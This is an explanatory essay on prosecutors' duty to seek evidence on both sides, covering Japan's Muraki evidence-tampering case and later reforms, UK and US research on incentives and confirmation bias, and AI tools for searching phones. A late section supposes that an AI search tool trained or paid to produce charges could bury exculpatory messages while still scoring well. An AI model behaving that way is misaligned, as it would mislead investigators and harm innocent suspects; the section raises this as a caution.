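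### Inspections since 2024

Many rape investigators still lack the training for the work. In August 2024 police inspectors found that in nearly every force, half the staff in specialist rape teams were not fully qualified. Half the forces inspected also regularly sent these investigators to help at events such as football matches, according to ITV News' *Rape suspects' arrests being delayed as police being diverted to festivals* (2024). In July 2026 inspectors found that Thames Valley Police often gave rape cases to officers without the right qualifications, according to Police Professional's *TVP assigning rape cases to unqualified investigators, inspection finds* (2026).

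HMCPSI and HMICFRS's *Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025) found that the reforms to disclosure and case preparation had also made the work less efficient and increased tension between police and prosecutors. The *Crown Prosecution Service and National Police Chiefs' Council response* (2025) says that the inspectors did their fieldwork in 2022 and 2023, and that the process has improved substantially since then.

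Another inspection in July 2025 criticised prosecutors' early work on rape cases. According to the Independent, inspectors found that prosecutors focused too much on the victim's credibility and too little on how the suspect had behaved before and after the alleged attack. This criticism is compatible with a duty of objectivity, since a suspect's behaviour can support his account as well as contradict it. But the inspectors wanted prosecutors to build stronger cases, and a prosecutor who examines the suspect's behaviour only for that purpose may miss evidence in the suspect's favour.

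*Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), a review that led the government to propose wider use of AI in disclosure, found that some officers still didn't know whether the disclosure test was objective or subjective. Parliament had made the test objective two decades earlier by removing the words "in the prosecutor's opinion".

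## What did Japan change after Osaka prosecutors tampered with evidence?

In July 2009 a prosecutor in Osaka changed the date of a file on a floppy disk because the real date helped the woman he had charged. This was a crime, whereas the officer in Liam Allan's case had been careless. The tampering led Japan to change how prosecutors store evidence, question suspects and tell the defence what evidence they hold. The new rules have made it harder to hide evidence, but they have done less to make anyone look for it, and until 2026 they did almost nothing for people already convicted.

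### A certificate with the wrong date

Japanese disability organisations can post their periodicals for 8 yen each instead of the usual 120 yen. A group called Rin no Kai posed as such an organisation so that it could mail advertising cheaply. It obtained the required health ministry certificate, dated 28 May 2004. The certificate carried the genuine seal of a section chief, Atsuko Muraki, but the ministry had no record of approving it.

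Osaka's special investigation department, whose prosecutors investigate corruption and financial crime without the police, took up the case in 2009. By then Muraki was a senior ministry official. The Supreme Public Prosecutors Office's review of what went wrong, *いわゆる厚労省元局長無罪事件における捜査・公判活動の問題点等について* (2010), reports that the department's head, Hiromichi Otsubo, told the lead prosecutor, Tsunehiko Maeda, that his "mission" was to get as far as Muraki.

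No physical evidence showed that Muraki had been involved. Neither her diary nor the diary of Rin no Kai's chairman mentioned the meeting where she had supposedly handed over the certificate. The case rested on statements, especially one from Tsutomu Kamimura, the junior official who had typed the certificate. He first said he had forged it alone. After five days in custody, he signed a statement that Muraki had told him to do it. He later testified that when his memory was vague, the prosecutor had suggested combining the other witnesses' accounts, like a majority vote.

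The post office had asked Rin no Kai for the certificate around 8 June 2004 and received it around 10 June, so the prosecutors believed Muraki had given the order in those few days and Kamimura had backdated the document. But investigators had found a floppy disk at Kamimura's home, and the file with the certificate's text had last been changed at 1:20 a.m. on 1 June, a week too early to fit their theory.

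Maeda's answer was that Kamimura might have typed the text on 1 June, hesitated, and printed and sealed it only after Muraki's order. This was possible, according to the review, but Maeda never had the disk examined to find out when Kamimura had printed the file. Investigators did so in 2010, when Maeda was the suspect, and found that Kamimura had printed it at 1:19 the same night he typed it. Maeda also kept the problem from his superiors, because he feared a reprimand, and from most of his colleagues, because he didn't want to confuse them with evidence against the theory.

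### The printout that kept the real date

Prosecutors arrested Muraki on 14 June 2009 and charged her on 4 July. On 13 July Maeda used his own computer to change the file's date to the evening of 8 June 2004, which fitted the prosecution's theory. He returned the disk to Kamimura so that prosecutors would no longer hold it and would not have to disclose it.

Two weeks before Maeda changed the date on the disk, the department had produced a report with a printout of the file's details, including the real date. In November 2009 the defence argued that Kamimura had made the certificate before 1:20 a.m. on 1 June, and the court admitted the report as evidence on the first day of the trial, in January 2010. So the altered date never misled the judges, and anyone who compared the disk with the printout could see that the dates differed. A tamper-evident log could likewise reveal changes to evidence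 that an AI investigator handles.

That January the trial prosecutors heard what Maeda had done, and one of them reported it. Otsubo and his deputy, Motoaki Saga, told Maeda to describe the change as an accident and assured the head of the Osaka office that there was no problem. Maeda joined the trial team in February. In June the prosecution still asked the judges to convict.

By then the prosecution had lost most of its evidence. The judges had rejected the statements of Kamimura and two other witnesses because they doubted how prosecutors had obtained them. A member of parliament who had supposedly lobbied for the certificate testified that he was playing golf at the time of the alleged meeting, and the golf course broadly confirmed this. Prosecutors had not questioned him before they charged Muraki. The court acquitted her on 10 September 2010, after she had spent 164 days in detention,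 according to *Railroaded*, an account of her case.

On 21 September the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper reported that it had had the returned disk examined, and the date did not match the printout. The Supreme Public Prosecutors Office arrested Maeda the same day. In April 2011 he was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to The Japan Times' *Prosecutor sentenced* (2011). On 30 March 2012 the Osaka District Court convicted Otsubo and Saga of covering up his crime, according to The Japan Times' *Prosecution's organizational ills* (2012).

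The review found no firm evidence that Maeda believed Muraki was innocent. He said he had wanted to avoid a difficult trial and his superiors' anger. If so, he had already failed Muraki in June by leaving the disk unexamined, though that was not a crime.

### Written principles and internal inspectors

The review announced 12 measures. Special investigation departments would seal original disks and work on copies. Lead prosecutors would have to show their superiors all the documents in a case, including those that weakened it, and a higher office would have to approve charges against anyone they had arrested. These measures would have made it harder for Maeda to tamper with evidence and to keep quiet about the disk. But the review also admitted that many of the same lessons had appeared in 2007 reports on two earlier wrongful prosecutions, and that prosecutors had been told of them before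 the Muraki investigation began.

*検察の再生に向けて* (March 2011), a report by a committee advising the justice minister, recommended that prosecutors publish a code of conduct and stressed that they must not aim only at convictions. Senior prosecutors adopted the Principles of Prosecution that September. Under the Principles, prosecutors are to collect evidence on both sides and not treat a conviction as a goal in itself. Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure contains no explicit duty of objectivity, so the Principles are the nearest Japan has to section 160(2) of the German Code.

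A suspect cannot enforce the Principles. In a note to staff, *「検察の理念」の策定に当たって* (2011), the Prosecutor-General described them as a guide to the basic attitude prosecutors should bring to their work. Kito (2020) argues in *現行の「検察の理念」の論点について* that the document should have been a code of ethics, and that framing it as a set of ideals leaves prosecutors' duties vague. He also finds it unclear which passages bind the organisation and which bind each prosecutor.

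The Supreme Public Prosecutors Office also set up an inspection department in 2011 to investigate complaints about prosecutors. One of its reports, *監察調査の結果について* (2023), concerns a Hiroshima city councillor accused of taking 300,000 yen in a vote-buying scheme. His lawyers alleged that a prosecutor had promised not to charge him, and produced a recording the councillor had secretly made during questioning. The inspectors interviewed the prosecutors and studied the recording, without which they would have had to decide whether to believe a colleague or the defendant. They concluded that the questioning had been improper.

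### Recorded interrogations

Parliament passed a broader reform in 2016, after long debate in an official panel that included Muraki. Since June 2019 investigators have had to record the whole interrogation of suspects in custody in serious cases tried with lay judges and in cases that prosecutors investigate without the police. These recordings let judges see how a statement was obtained. The judges at Muraki's trial had none, and the prosecutors had thrown away their interview notes. A notebook that Kamimura had kept in his cell helped the judges to believe him.

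The rule covers only a few percent of criminal cases. It does not apply to witnesses or to suspects who are not in custody, which is why the Hiroshima councillor needed his own recorder. Even in the Muraki case, it would have left out one of the three witnesses whose statements the judges rejected, because prosecutors questioned him without arresting him.

Recording also doesn't always restrain the questioner. In 2019 the same Osaka department was investigating Shinobu Yamagishi, the president of a property company, for embezzlement. A prosecutor banged on the desk and shouted at one of Yamagishi's subordinates on camera. The subordinate implicated Yamagishi, whom a court acquitted in 2021. In August 2024 the Osaka High Court ordered the prosecutor to stand trial for abusing a suspect, the first such order against a Japanese prosecutor. The recording was vital evidence for that order, but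 by then Yamagishi had already spent about eight months in detention.

### Lists of evidence

The 2016 law also lets the defence ask for a list of the evidence the prosecutor holds. Japan's Ministry of Justice presents this as one of the system's protections for defendants. Before the reform, defence lawyers could ask for certain types of evidence but often had to guess what existed.

The right applies only in cases that go through a formal pre-trial conference, which is compulsory for trials with lay judges but otherwise up to the court. The list gives the name and quantity of each object, and the title, date and author of each document, but not their contents. A copied phone could therefore appear as a single item, as on an English schedule. The list omits anything the police never passed to the prosecutor. In Muraki's case, a list would have included the report with the printout but not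 the disk, because Maeda had already returned it.

### The dryers that nobody tested

Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder. Exporters needed a licence for any dryer that could be sterilised without being taken apart, because it might be used to make biological weapons. In March 2020 Tokyo police arrested the company's president and two colleagues for exporting dryers without a licence. The men said the dryers could not be sterilised that way, and employees told the police that some parts would not get hot enough to kill bacteria.

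The police could have checked this with a heater and a thermometer, but they did not test the parts the employees had named. Prosecutors charged the men anyway, and judges repeatedly refused them bail. One of them, Shizuo Aijima, developed stomach cancer in detention and died in February 2021. The defence ran its own heating tests, and prosecutors withdrew the charges in July 2021, days before the trial was due to start.

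On 28 May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests and charges were unlawful, and awarded the company, its president, his surviving colleague and Aijima's family about 166 million yen. It found that the police's reading of the export rule was unreasonable, that proper checks would have shown the rule did not cover the dryers, and that an officer had misled one of the men during questioning. Neither the state nor the Tokyo government appealed.

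None of the reforms would have required the missing test. The rule on recordings did not apply, because the police had led the investigation and lay judges do not try that charge. A list of evidence could not have included measurements that nobody had taken. Under the Principles, prosecutors were supposed to gather evidence on both sides, but the men got a remedy only by suing the state, four years after the charges collapsed.

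### Does cautious charging protect the innocent?

Japanese prosecutors defend their system by pointing to the people they don't charge. UNAFEI (2026), a United Nations training institute in Tokyo, explains that the police investigate most cases but cannot decide whether to prosecute. Prosecutors review the police's work and by custom charge only when they are highly confident of a conviction, which is one common explanation for Japan's conviction rate of above 99 percent. An innocent person who is tried can lose their job and reputation even if acquitted, so it is better to stop a weak case early.

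The strict charging standard probably spares many innocent people, though nobody can count them. But a prosecutor who wants near certainty before she charges also has a strong reason to press for a confession, and to keep questioning a suspect who won't talk. Ishida (2011), in *起訴の基準に関する一試論*, connects the standard with the right to silence, which suspects in Japan have seldom used.

The threshold is also only as reliable as the investigation behind it. Maeda was confident when he charged Muraki, and the prosecutor in the Ohkawara case had statements and a police theory that seemed to fit, but each had left a simple physical fact unchecked. Withdrawing a charge is also more embarrassing for an office that has told the public it charges only the guilty.

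### Hakamata and the new retrial law

The 2016 reforms applied to trials, so they gave no rights to people whose convictions were already final. Iwao Hakamata was sentenced to death in 1968 for murdering a family of four. The main evidence was bloodstained clothes that workers found in a tank of miso 14 months after the killings. In 2010, three decades after his sentence became final, prosecutors disclosed colour photographs in which the stains still looked red. Defence experiments indicated that blood would have darkened after so long in miso.

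A court ordered a retrial and released Hakamata in 2014, but prosecutors appealed, and the order did not become final until 2023. On 26 September 2024 the Shizuoka District Court acquitted him, at 88, and found that investigators had fabricated evidence, including the clothes. In *The Acquittal of Hakamada Iwao and Criminal Justice Reform in Japan*, one of his lawyers says the defence repeatedly asked for more evidence and prosecutors "just kept refusing". The Prosecutor-General did not appeal but publicly disputed the finding of fabrication.

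Japanese courts concluded 1,218 retrial applications from 2019 to 2023 and ordered only 7 cases reopened, according to Supreme Court figures cited in *1,218 Retrial Applications Concluded in Five Years and 7 Orders to Reopen* (Yokota, 2026). Many of the applications may have been hopeless, but the low success rate is hard to interpret because applicants had no right to see what the prosecution held. Hiromu Sakahara died in prison in 2011 while serving a life sentence for a robbery and murder. A court ordered his retrial in 2018, partly because of previously unreleased photographs of a crime-scene re-enactment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan's Life Prisoner for 'Robbery and Murder' Acquitted Only After Death*. Prosecutors appealed, and said only in June 2026 that they would no longer try to prove his guilt, as Jiji Press' *Life-Sentenced Japanese Man Likely to Be Acquitted after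 Death* (2026) reports.

Parliament changed the retrial law on 17 July 2026. 日本時事新聞's *再審開始への検察官抗告、「十分な根拠」がある場合に限定 改正刑訴法が8月施行* (2026) describes the new rules. Since 13 August, prosecutors may appeal against a retrial order only if they have sufficient grounds to think a court should overturn it, and the government must publish their reasons. Courts should try to decide such appeals within a year. The change might have shortened Hakamata's wait, but it might not have prevented the prosecutors' 2014 appeal, because a higher court agreed with them in 2018.

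The part on evidence had not taken effect by November 2026 but must do so by July 2027. Judges who open a full hearing will then have to order prosecutors to submit evidence related to the applicant's grounds, if the judges consider it appropriate after weighing the evidence's relevance, the need for it and any harm it might cause. Applicants and their lawyers may not pass the evidence on for purposes outside the case, so they could not give a newspaper a photograph like those of Hakamata's clothes.

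The opposition wanted to ban prosecutors' appeals altogether and make prosecutors show the court a list of their evidence, but the lower house rejected its bill. Sohei Nihi, a Communist member of parliament, warned that the government's version could even narrow disclosure because it left too much to prosecutors' judgment, according to *請求人に直接開示を* (2026) in his party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. Under the law, judges should still not define relevant evidence too narrowly. The law leaves the question of lists to a review every five years, and its new evidence rules will generally not apply to people who have already asked for a retrial.

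## What pulls prosecutors away from neutrality?

Tsunehiko Maeda, the Osaka prosecutor who altered the floppy disk, feared his superiors, and he may also have believed that Atsuko Muraki was guilty. Research on why prosecutors lose neutrality deals mostly with these two causes. Economists and lawyers study incentives such as elections, promotions and conviction rates. Psychologists study how an early belief in someone's guilt changes how people read later evidence. Reformers need to know which matters more, because better incentives may not help a prosecutor who reads the 12 messages and sincerely sees nothing in them.

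### What a 95 percent conviction rate can hide

Suppose two prosecution offices each receive 200 cases from the police. The first looks for evidence on both sides, drops 100 weak cases and takes the other 100 to court, where judges convict 95. The second charges all 200 suspects. If the judges saw all the evidence, they would convict 150 and acquit 50, but the office hides exculpatory evidence in 40 of those 50 cases and wins them too. Its 190 convictions also give it a 95 percent conviction rate. A minister who looked only at the rates couldn't tell the two offices apart, and one who counted convictions would prefer the second.

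The second office could get the same result without hiding anything. If the police had never looked for evidence that might help the defense in those 40 cases, the office's prosecutors would win them with a clear conscience.

An office can also raise its conviction rate by dropping every case that looks hard to prove, including many against guilty people. This was the worry about the CPS's conviction-rate targets in rape cases. A prosecutor who drops a difficult case to protect her figures may spare an innocent suspect, but she hasn't found out whether he is innocent, and she may have abandoned a victim.

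Even an honest conviction rate depends on which cases it includes. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000) report in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* that American federal prosecutors won 85 percent of their cases in 1995. Among defendants who pleaded not guilty, the rate was only 31 percent, because courts dismissed many of the charges. Among those who went to trial, it was 77 percent.

### Careful prosecutors or obedient judges?

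Japanese courts convicted all but 45 of 49,643 defendants in 1994, a rate of 99.9 percent. Most defendants had confessed, and only about 7 percent contested the charges, but the courts convicted 98.8 percent of those too. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that two different systems could produce such figures. Prosecutors might screen suspects carefully and charge only the guilty. Or they might screen carelessly and judges might convict almost everyone anyway, in which case many innocent people could be in prison. Ramseyer and Rasmusen rule out careless screening with fair judges in Japan, because it would produce more acquittals.

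The researchers had no independent way of knowing who was guilty, so they tested whether judges had a reason to convict. Japanese judges move between posts throughout their careers, and a long time in a branch office is a bad sign for their careers. The study followed 321 judges who had published an opinion in a criminal case in 1976 or 1979. Judges who acquitted a defendant while sitting alone spent an extra year and a half in branch offices over the next decade. If a higher court reversed the acquittal, they spent an extra three years there, but judges whose convictions were reversed suffered no significant penalty.

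The penalties fell mainly on judges who had acquitted in politically charged cases or because of how they interpreted a statute. Judges who found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person seemed to suffer no harm, so the penalties are weaker evidence of obedient judges than they first appear. Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore prefer the first explanation, careful screening by prosecutors, which they attribute to small budgets. By their estimate, Japanese prosecutors each dealt with about 700 arrests a year, excluding traffic offences, compared with 480 for American state prosecutors. The Japanese prosecutors had time only for the strongest cases and charged just 17.5 percent of the people arrested under the Criminal Code.

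The argument about judges is more convincing than the argument about budgets. *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* (Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer, 2009), a study of American prosecutors by the same two scholars and a colleague, reports that offices with bigger budgets had higher conviction rates after allowing for other differences. Neither study shows that the strongest cases are the right ones, and a case can look strong because nobody tested the dryers.

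The sociologist David Johnson, whom Ramseyer and Rasmusen quote, found that Japanese prosecutors lost status in the ministry if it blamed them for an acquittal. That threat gives a prosecutor good reason to look for evidence that might clear a suspect before she brings a charge, but once she has brought it, she has a reason to hope that nobody finds such evidence.

### Elections and promotions

Most local prosecutors in the United States are elected. In *Prosecutor Politics*, Okafor (2021) gathered career data on more than 4,200 district attorneys in office between about 1986 and 2006, and compared election years with surrounding years in about 40 states. Prison admissions and the total length of sentences rose in election years, although arrests and crime did not. The rise in admissions was about as large as the difference between an office in the middle of its state's range and one at the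 80th percentile. The effect was larger when the district attorney had an opponent, and it shrank over the period as fewer Americans thought the courts were too lenient.

Okafor's results show that elections made prosecutors harsher, but they might have pursued more guilty people while taking the same care to protect the innocent. Appeals give a better clue about whether they became less careful. In western New York, appeal courts were about five to seven percentage points less likely to uphold a felony conviction if it came in the six months before the prosecutor's re-election. This suggests that prosecutors made more mistakes when voters were about to judge them, although the evidence covers one region and only the defendants who appealed, and courts overturn some guilty people's convictions because of legal errors.

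Voters can't easily correct this, because they know little about a prosecutor's daily work. Okafor suggests that they are more likely to notice when a suspect gets off lightly than when one is sentenced too harshly. They are even less likely to notice that a phone was never opened. Many voters also have no choice of candidate. According to UNC School of Law's *Carolina Law’s Prosecutors and Politics Project Releases New National Study* (2026), only 23 percent of 3,231 regular prosecutor elections from 2020 to 2024 were contested, down from 30 percent in 2014–2017. Electoral pressure may be weaker in most places today than in the years Okafor studied.

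Federal prosecutors aren't elected, but many are thinking about their next job. In *Salaries, Plea Rates, and the Career Objectives of Federal Prosecutors*, Boylan and Long (2005) found that assistant U.S. attorneys, who handle most federal prosecutions, were more likely to take cases to trial in districts with high private salaries. They think such districts attract lawyers who want trial experience to help them get private jobs later. This ambition could help or harm an innocent defendant. A trial tests the evidence in a way that a guilty plea does not, but a prosecutor who wants a trial has less reason to drop the case.

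In political corruption cases, federal prosecutors have tended to charge their party's opponents shortly before an election rather than after it, and this timing was associated with more promotions to appointed office. Yet researchers found no sign that the cases against opponents were weaker. Career incentives can therefore influence when a prosecutor brings a case without weakening the evidence.

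### What offices reward

The pressure inside an office can be more direct. *Why Do Brady Violations Happen?*, an article in the American defence lawyers' magazine The Champion, describes interviews in 2010 with 35 current and former prosecutors from seven offices. None of the offices had a system for rewarding good disclosure, and some judged staff by their win-loss records. A former prosecutor recalled that "you're there to win and have to win". Hardly anyone worried about professional discipline.

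Office policy and culture, together with prosecutors' own values, influenced disclosure more than the law did. In one office, prosecutors didn't tell the defence that a robbery victim had been drunk when he identified the suspect, because they thought this was irrelevant to the suspect's guilt. In another, which gave the defence its files, several people independently told the interviewers an admiring story about a colleague who had disclosed evidence that hurt her own case. The sample was small and prosecutors were describing their own conduct, but the story suggests that an office can make disclosure a source of pride.

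### Should offices stop counting?

Abolishing performance measures altogether would be a mistake. A very low conviction rate can be a sign that an office is putting people on trial with weak evidence, which harms innocent defendants even if the jury acquits them. The collapse in completed rape prosecutions in England and Wales was easier to challenge because someone had counted them. Without figures, supervisors would have to judge prosecutors by reputation, which may favour those who win the most memorable trials.

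The law professor Stephanos Bibas makes a related case for better management. He argues that neither general legislation nor later review of individual cases has controlled American prosecutors effectively, and he borrows ideas from companies, which also have to supervise employees who know more about the work than their managers do. Voters and victims could provide further checks, though Okafor's findings are a reason to be careful about relying on voters.

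A useful set of measures would include some that a one-sided prosecutor can't easily fake. An office could count the cases it dropped after finding exculpatory evidence and have an outsider reread a random sample of files. One analysis of 75 exonerations recommended that prosecutors also get credit for helping to correct wrongful convictions. The Champion found few offices that spot-checked files for disclosure. Such checks take hours of a lawyer's time, whereas a conviction rate takes almost no time to calculate, which probably helps explain its popularity.

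### How an early suspect shapes the search

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that support what one already believes. An officer who believes the complainant in the assault case may search her phone only for threats. If he finds a friendly message, he may decide she wrote it out of fear. He might be right, but he probably would not have thought of that explanation if he had started with the suspect's account.

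The blog post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes an experiment in which Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth tested this with a police file on a murder. Participants had to say halfway through the file whom they suspected, and nearly all named the obvious man. The second half contained stronger evidence against someone else, but they still tended to suspect the first man.

O'Brien (2009), in *A Recipe for Bias*, then tested whether incentives could make such a bias worse. She gave volunteers a realistic homicide file that included reports on interviews with 22 witnesses. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired. He had no alibi, and a shop assistant hesitantly placed him near the house about 15 minutes before the shooting. Later pages reported an unregistered gun from his flat but also moved the shooting back by an hour, which weakened the shop assistant's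 evidence. The file also included details about cocaine in the victim's bedroom and about his nephew, who had a gambling problem and stood to inherit a fortune.

In the first experiment, with 123 students, O'Brien told one group that they would record a short argument, which other people would rate for persuasiveness. She told a second group that she would judge how well they investigated, and a third that she would judge whether they got the right answer. A control group only read the file. The students who expected to persuade others interpreted ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than the control group did. They also changed their opinions on general questions, such as how far to trust an identification, to fit the case against him.

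They also wanted the police to spend more effort on Briggs. O'Brien had given everyone a list of 25 possible next steps, eight of which concerned him, and asked for the three most promising. This result matters most for a duty of objectivity because it concerns where people would look next. O'Brien found it again in a second experiment with 96 paid volunteers, although fewer of the other measures showed a bias. She offered a $50 gift certificate for the best performance in each group she judged. Nobody in that experiment had to name a suspect halfway through, so the participants leaned towards guilt without having committed themselves to it.

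O'Brien's participants had no careers at stake and had never met a victim. She argues that real prosecutors feel the same pressure more strongly, since they have accused someone in public and succeed only if they persuade a court. Her participants were mostly young and had no legal training, so professionals might do better, but she doubts it because doctors and bankers also favour evidence that supports their first judgement.

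### Swedish prosecutors before and after the charge

The best test of what pulls prosecutors away from neutrality comes from Sweden, where prosecutors have a duty of objectivity. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, gave 40 prosecutors eight scenarios about a suspect. In some, the prosecutors decided whether to arrest the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated how much they trusted the suspect's statement and how strong the evidence was, including a new and ambiguous item. They also decided whether to charge the suspect and what else to investigate.

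Before they charged anyone, the prosecutors could argue against their own views and weighed the evidence fairly evenly when deciding on the charge. After charging, they leaned towards guilt. The researchers gave the same task to 60 law and psychology students, who leaned towards guilt at every stage if the suspect had been arrested.

Swedish prosecutors seem able to think neutrally when their job requires it, and to stop when their job changes. This is encouraging for a duty of objectivity, but it doesn't prove that the duty caused the difference between prosecutors and students. Prosecutors also have more experience, and they knew that researchers were watching. Forty people's responses to short scenarios also can't show how prosecutors think under a heavy caseload.

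In Liam Allan's case the defence asked for the complainant's messages after the charge, when a prosecutor is most likely to regard such a request as a nuisance. This tendency makes the *Yekatom* ruling harder to accept, because confining the duty of objectivity to the investigation stage would remove it at about the time prosecutors need it most.

### How much does each cause explain?

Nobody has compared the effects of incentives and early belief in the same real cases. Studies of incentives cover thousands of actual prosecutors, but mostly measure how harsh they were. Studies of early belief show directly how people neglect one side of a case, but they tested only a few hundred people reading invented files.

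Incentives probably explain more of the deliberate concealment. Michael Nifong and Maeda both knew about the evidence that hurt their cases. Early belief better explains evidence that nobody looked for, such as Allan's messages or the temperature inside the Ohkawara dryers. O'Brien's work suggests that such belief can arise with very little encouragement. Most disclosure failures also likely come from negligence, mistakes or bias, according to The Champion's article, though the research is limited. If so, abolishing elections and conviction targets would prevent some misconduct but leave many one-sided searches. German prosecutors have neither, and office habits still shape how thoroughly they investigate.

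The causes also reinforce each other. O'Brien's instruction to be persuasive was an incentive, and it changed what people sincerely believed about Briggs. A prosecutor in an office that celebrates wins may therefore withhold evidence without meaning to, because she no longer notices what she ought to disclose.

People can keep believing something after the evidence that convinced them is gone. In-Mind's *From Pervasive Beliefs To Wrongful Convictions* describes the Schiedam Park murder case in the Netherlands, in which a suspect confessed and then withdrew his confession. Investigators continued to treat the confession as evidence of guilt and interrogated him for another four months.

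### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to make people write down why they might be wrong. In a second experiment, O'Brien and Ellsworth had participants list reasons why their suspect might be innocent, which reduced the bias. The exercise takes little effort, and a supervisor can read the list. But the participants were volunteers with no stake in the case. A busy prosecutor who has to make such a list for every case may soon start repeating the same reasons.

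Another remedy is to change the decision-maker, since a prosecutor who didn't order the arrest has no earlier decision to defend. Swedish researchers have tested this on working professionals. Besides prosecutors, *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin) studied 60 police officers, and in some of their scenarios one person decided to apprehend the suspect and another questioned him. *‘Guilty, no doubt’* (Lidén, 2019) examined how deciding to detain someone affects judges' later assessments of guilt. The idea is sensible, but the main finding about prosecutors concerned when they decided, so it is too early to promise that a new decision-maker will be neutral.

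Most of the lawyers who took over Allan's case relied on the officer's word. A new decision-maker can correct an earlier belief only if she sees the evidence itself, or at least learns what nobody has checked.

O'Brien also wanted prosecutors to answer for how they investigate, including the leads they chose not to follow. Earlier psychological research supports this, but in her own experiments, people who expected their methods to be judged did no better than the control group. She thinks the instructions may have been too weak, or that untrained people may have tried harder without knowing what to look for. There is still little evidence for remedies in general. A review of 30 papers on bias in evaluating criminal evidence found only six that described or tested a way to reduce it, and the success of these methods varied.

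### Rewards for a machine

An AI investigator has no career to advance or election to win, but what its makers reward in training and what its buyers pay for can still pull it away from neutrality. If a police force judges a search tool by how many of its leads end in charges, the vendor has a commercial reason to make it good at finding incriminating evidence. The tool could rank the 12 messages last and still get an excellent score, because nobody would know they were there.

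Accuracy figures can be as ambiguous as conviction rates. Suppose a developer tests a charging system on old cases and counts each prosecutor's decision as correct. The system could agree with 95 percent of those decisions and still repeat every mistake that came from a one-sided investigation. To find those mistakes, the developer would need cases where someone had independently established what the police missed.

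Instructions can also weaken neutrality. O'Brien turned students into advocates with only a few sentences, and an officer who asks software to build the strongest case against a suspect is giving it much the same task. How far AI models lean in response needs to be measured, since they may not behave like students. A cautious buyer would still separate the search for evidence from the drafting of the indictment, and would reward finding evidence both for and against the suspect.

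Software would make the human remedies easier to apply. A police force could run a second search that starts from the suspect's account, or have the system list reasons he might be innocent every time it names him. But if the second search used only the first one's summary, it would have the same problem as the lawyers who took over Allan's case.

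## Can software find the exculpatory material that people miss?

A good search program might well have found the messages that ended Liam Allan's trial, because the police already had a copy of the phone's contents. It could not have found the Facebook messages missing from Danny Kay's case, because the police had never collected them. Software can search only what investigators already hold, but it can process far more of it than an officer has time to read. How much it finds depends on the search method and on what the officer tells it to look for.

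### Three ways to search a phone

Keyword search is the oldest method, and police use it every day. As Fisher explains in his review of disclosure, the software extracts the text of every item, builds an index and lists the items that contain the words an officer enters. The officer can also search for words with the same stem or a similar meaning, require two words to appear close together, or limit the search to certain dates. Because the software selects messages by the words they contain, a search for "hurt" in the assault case might find threats and injuries, but it wouldn't find "I had a lovely time".

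A trained classifier learns from an officer's decisions instead. Technology-assisted review, in which software ranks or classifies a large collection so that people read only part of it, usually relies on this kind of classifier. The officer first reads a sample and labels each item relevant or not relevant. The software identifies the features that distinguish the two groups, scores everything else and lists it from most to least likely to be relevant. As she works down the list, her new decisions refine the scores. The software can also flag items where its score conflicts with her label, so she can correct any mistakes.

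Fisher warns that this process relies on accurate decisions at the start. If the officer labels only threats as relevant, the software will look for more threats, and each round will reinforce her mistake. Helpful messages may also be too rare for the software to learn from. If she labels a random sample of 2,000 of the 60,000 messages, there is about a two in three chance that it contains none of the 12 helpful ones, which would leave the software with no examples. She could invent a few examples for the software based on the suspect's account, but only if she has taken his account seriously enough to think of doing so.

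A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, doesn't need a labelled sample. The officer describes the case in ordinary language, including the suspect's account, and asks whether each message supports either side's version. If the model also receives the surrounding conversation, it can often work out that "T" is the suspect or that an apparent threat is a joke. The model judges relevance by the officer's written instruction, which is therefore the method's weak point. Eddison-Cook (2026), in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, warns that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question and can be fluent and confident but wrong. An officer will notice if a flagged message turns out to be harmless, but she won't notice if the model has wrongly dismissed one, because she will never open it.

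These methods work better together than alone. A keyword search for the suspect's name takes almost no effort, and anyone can repeat it. A language model can then search the rest of the phone for relevant messages that don't name him.

### What 90 percent recall means for 12 messages

Recall is the share of helpful items that a search finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are helpful. Suppose the software has 90 percent recall and flags 2 percent of the unhelpful messages. It would find about 11 of the 12 helpful messages (0.9 × 12 = 10.8) and flag about 1,200 others (0.02 × 59,988).

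Precision would then be below 1 percent, since only about one flagged message in 110 would help the suspect. The software would still be worth using, because at ten seconds per message an officer could read everything it flagged in under three and a half hours, instead of spending 167 hours on the whole phone.

A vendor's figure for overall accuracy would be almost useless to the police. A program that flagged no messages would classify 59,988 of the 60,000 correctly, making it 99.98 percent accurate, but it would miss all 12 exculpatory messages.

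With 90 percent recall, the software would find about 11 of the 12 messages on average, but its chance of finding all 12 would be only 28 percent (0.9 to the power 12). This assumes that the misses are independent, so that missing one message makes it no more likely that the software will miss another. The chance of missing exactly one is 38 percent, and the chance of missing two or more is 34 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding all 12, recall would have to be about 99.1 percent.

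Whether a miss does any harm depends on which message is missed. If 11 of the 12 are friendly texts to the suspect, the defence can make the same argument with ten of them. The twelfth might be the complainant telling a friend that nothing had happened that evening, which could help the defence more than all the others together. Missing either kind lowers recall by the same amount. Messages can also change each other's meaning, as they did in Kay's case, though the jury never learned this. An officer should therefore read the conversation around each flagged message, where she would probably also find some of the messages the software had missed.

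The assumption of independence is optimistic, because software tends to miss similar items together. It may fail on every voice message, or on every message in a dialect it handles badly. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and corruption, discovered a fault of this kind in February 2024 in its use of Axcelerate, a program that learns from reviewers and then ranks documents by how likely they are to meet the disclosure test. A setup mistake had caused searches to leave out some documents with certain formatting. Fisher reports that the SFO corrected the settings, began to re-analyse older material where necessary, and had found nothing significant by the time he wrote.

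An average can hide such a fault. A tool might find all 12 messages on nine phones out of ten and none on the tenth. Its average recall would still be 90 percent, the same as before, and most suspects would prefer it because their chance of a complete result would rise from 28 to 90 percent. But the tenth suspect's lawyer would be told the same thing as every other lawyer, that the police searched the phone with a tool that finds 90 percent of relevant messages.

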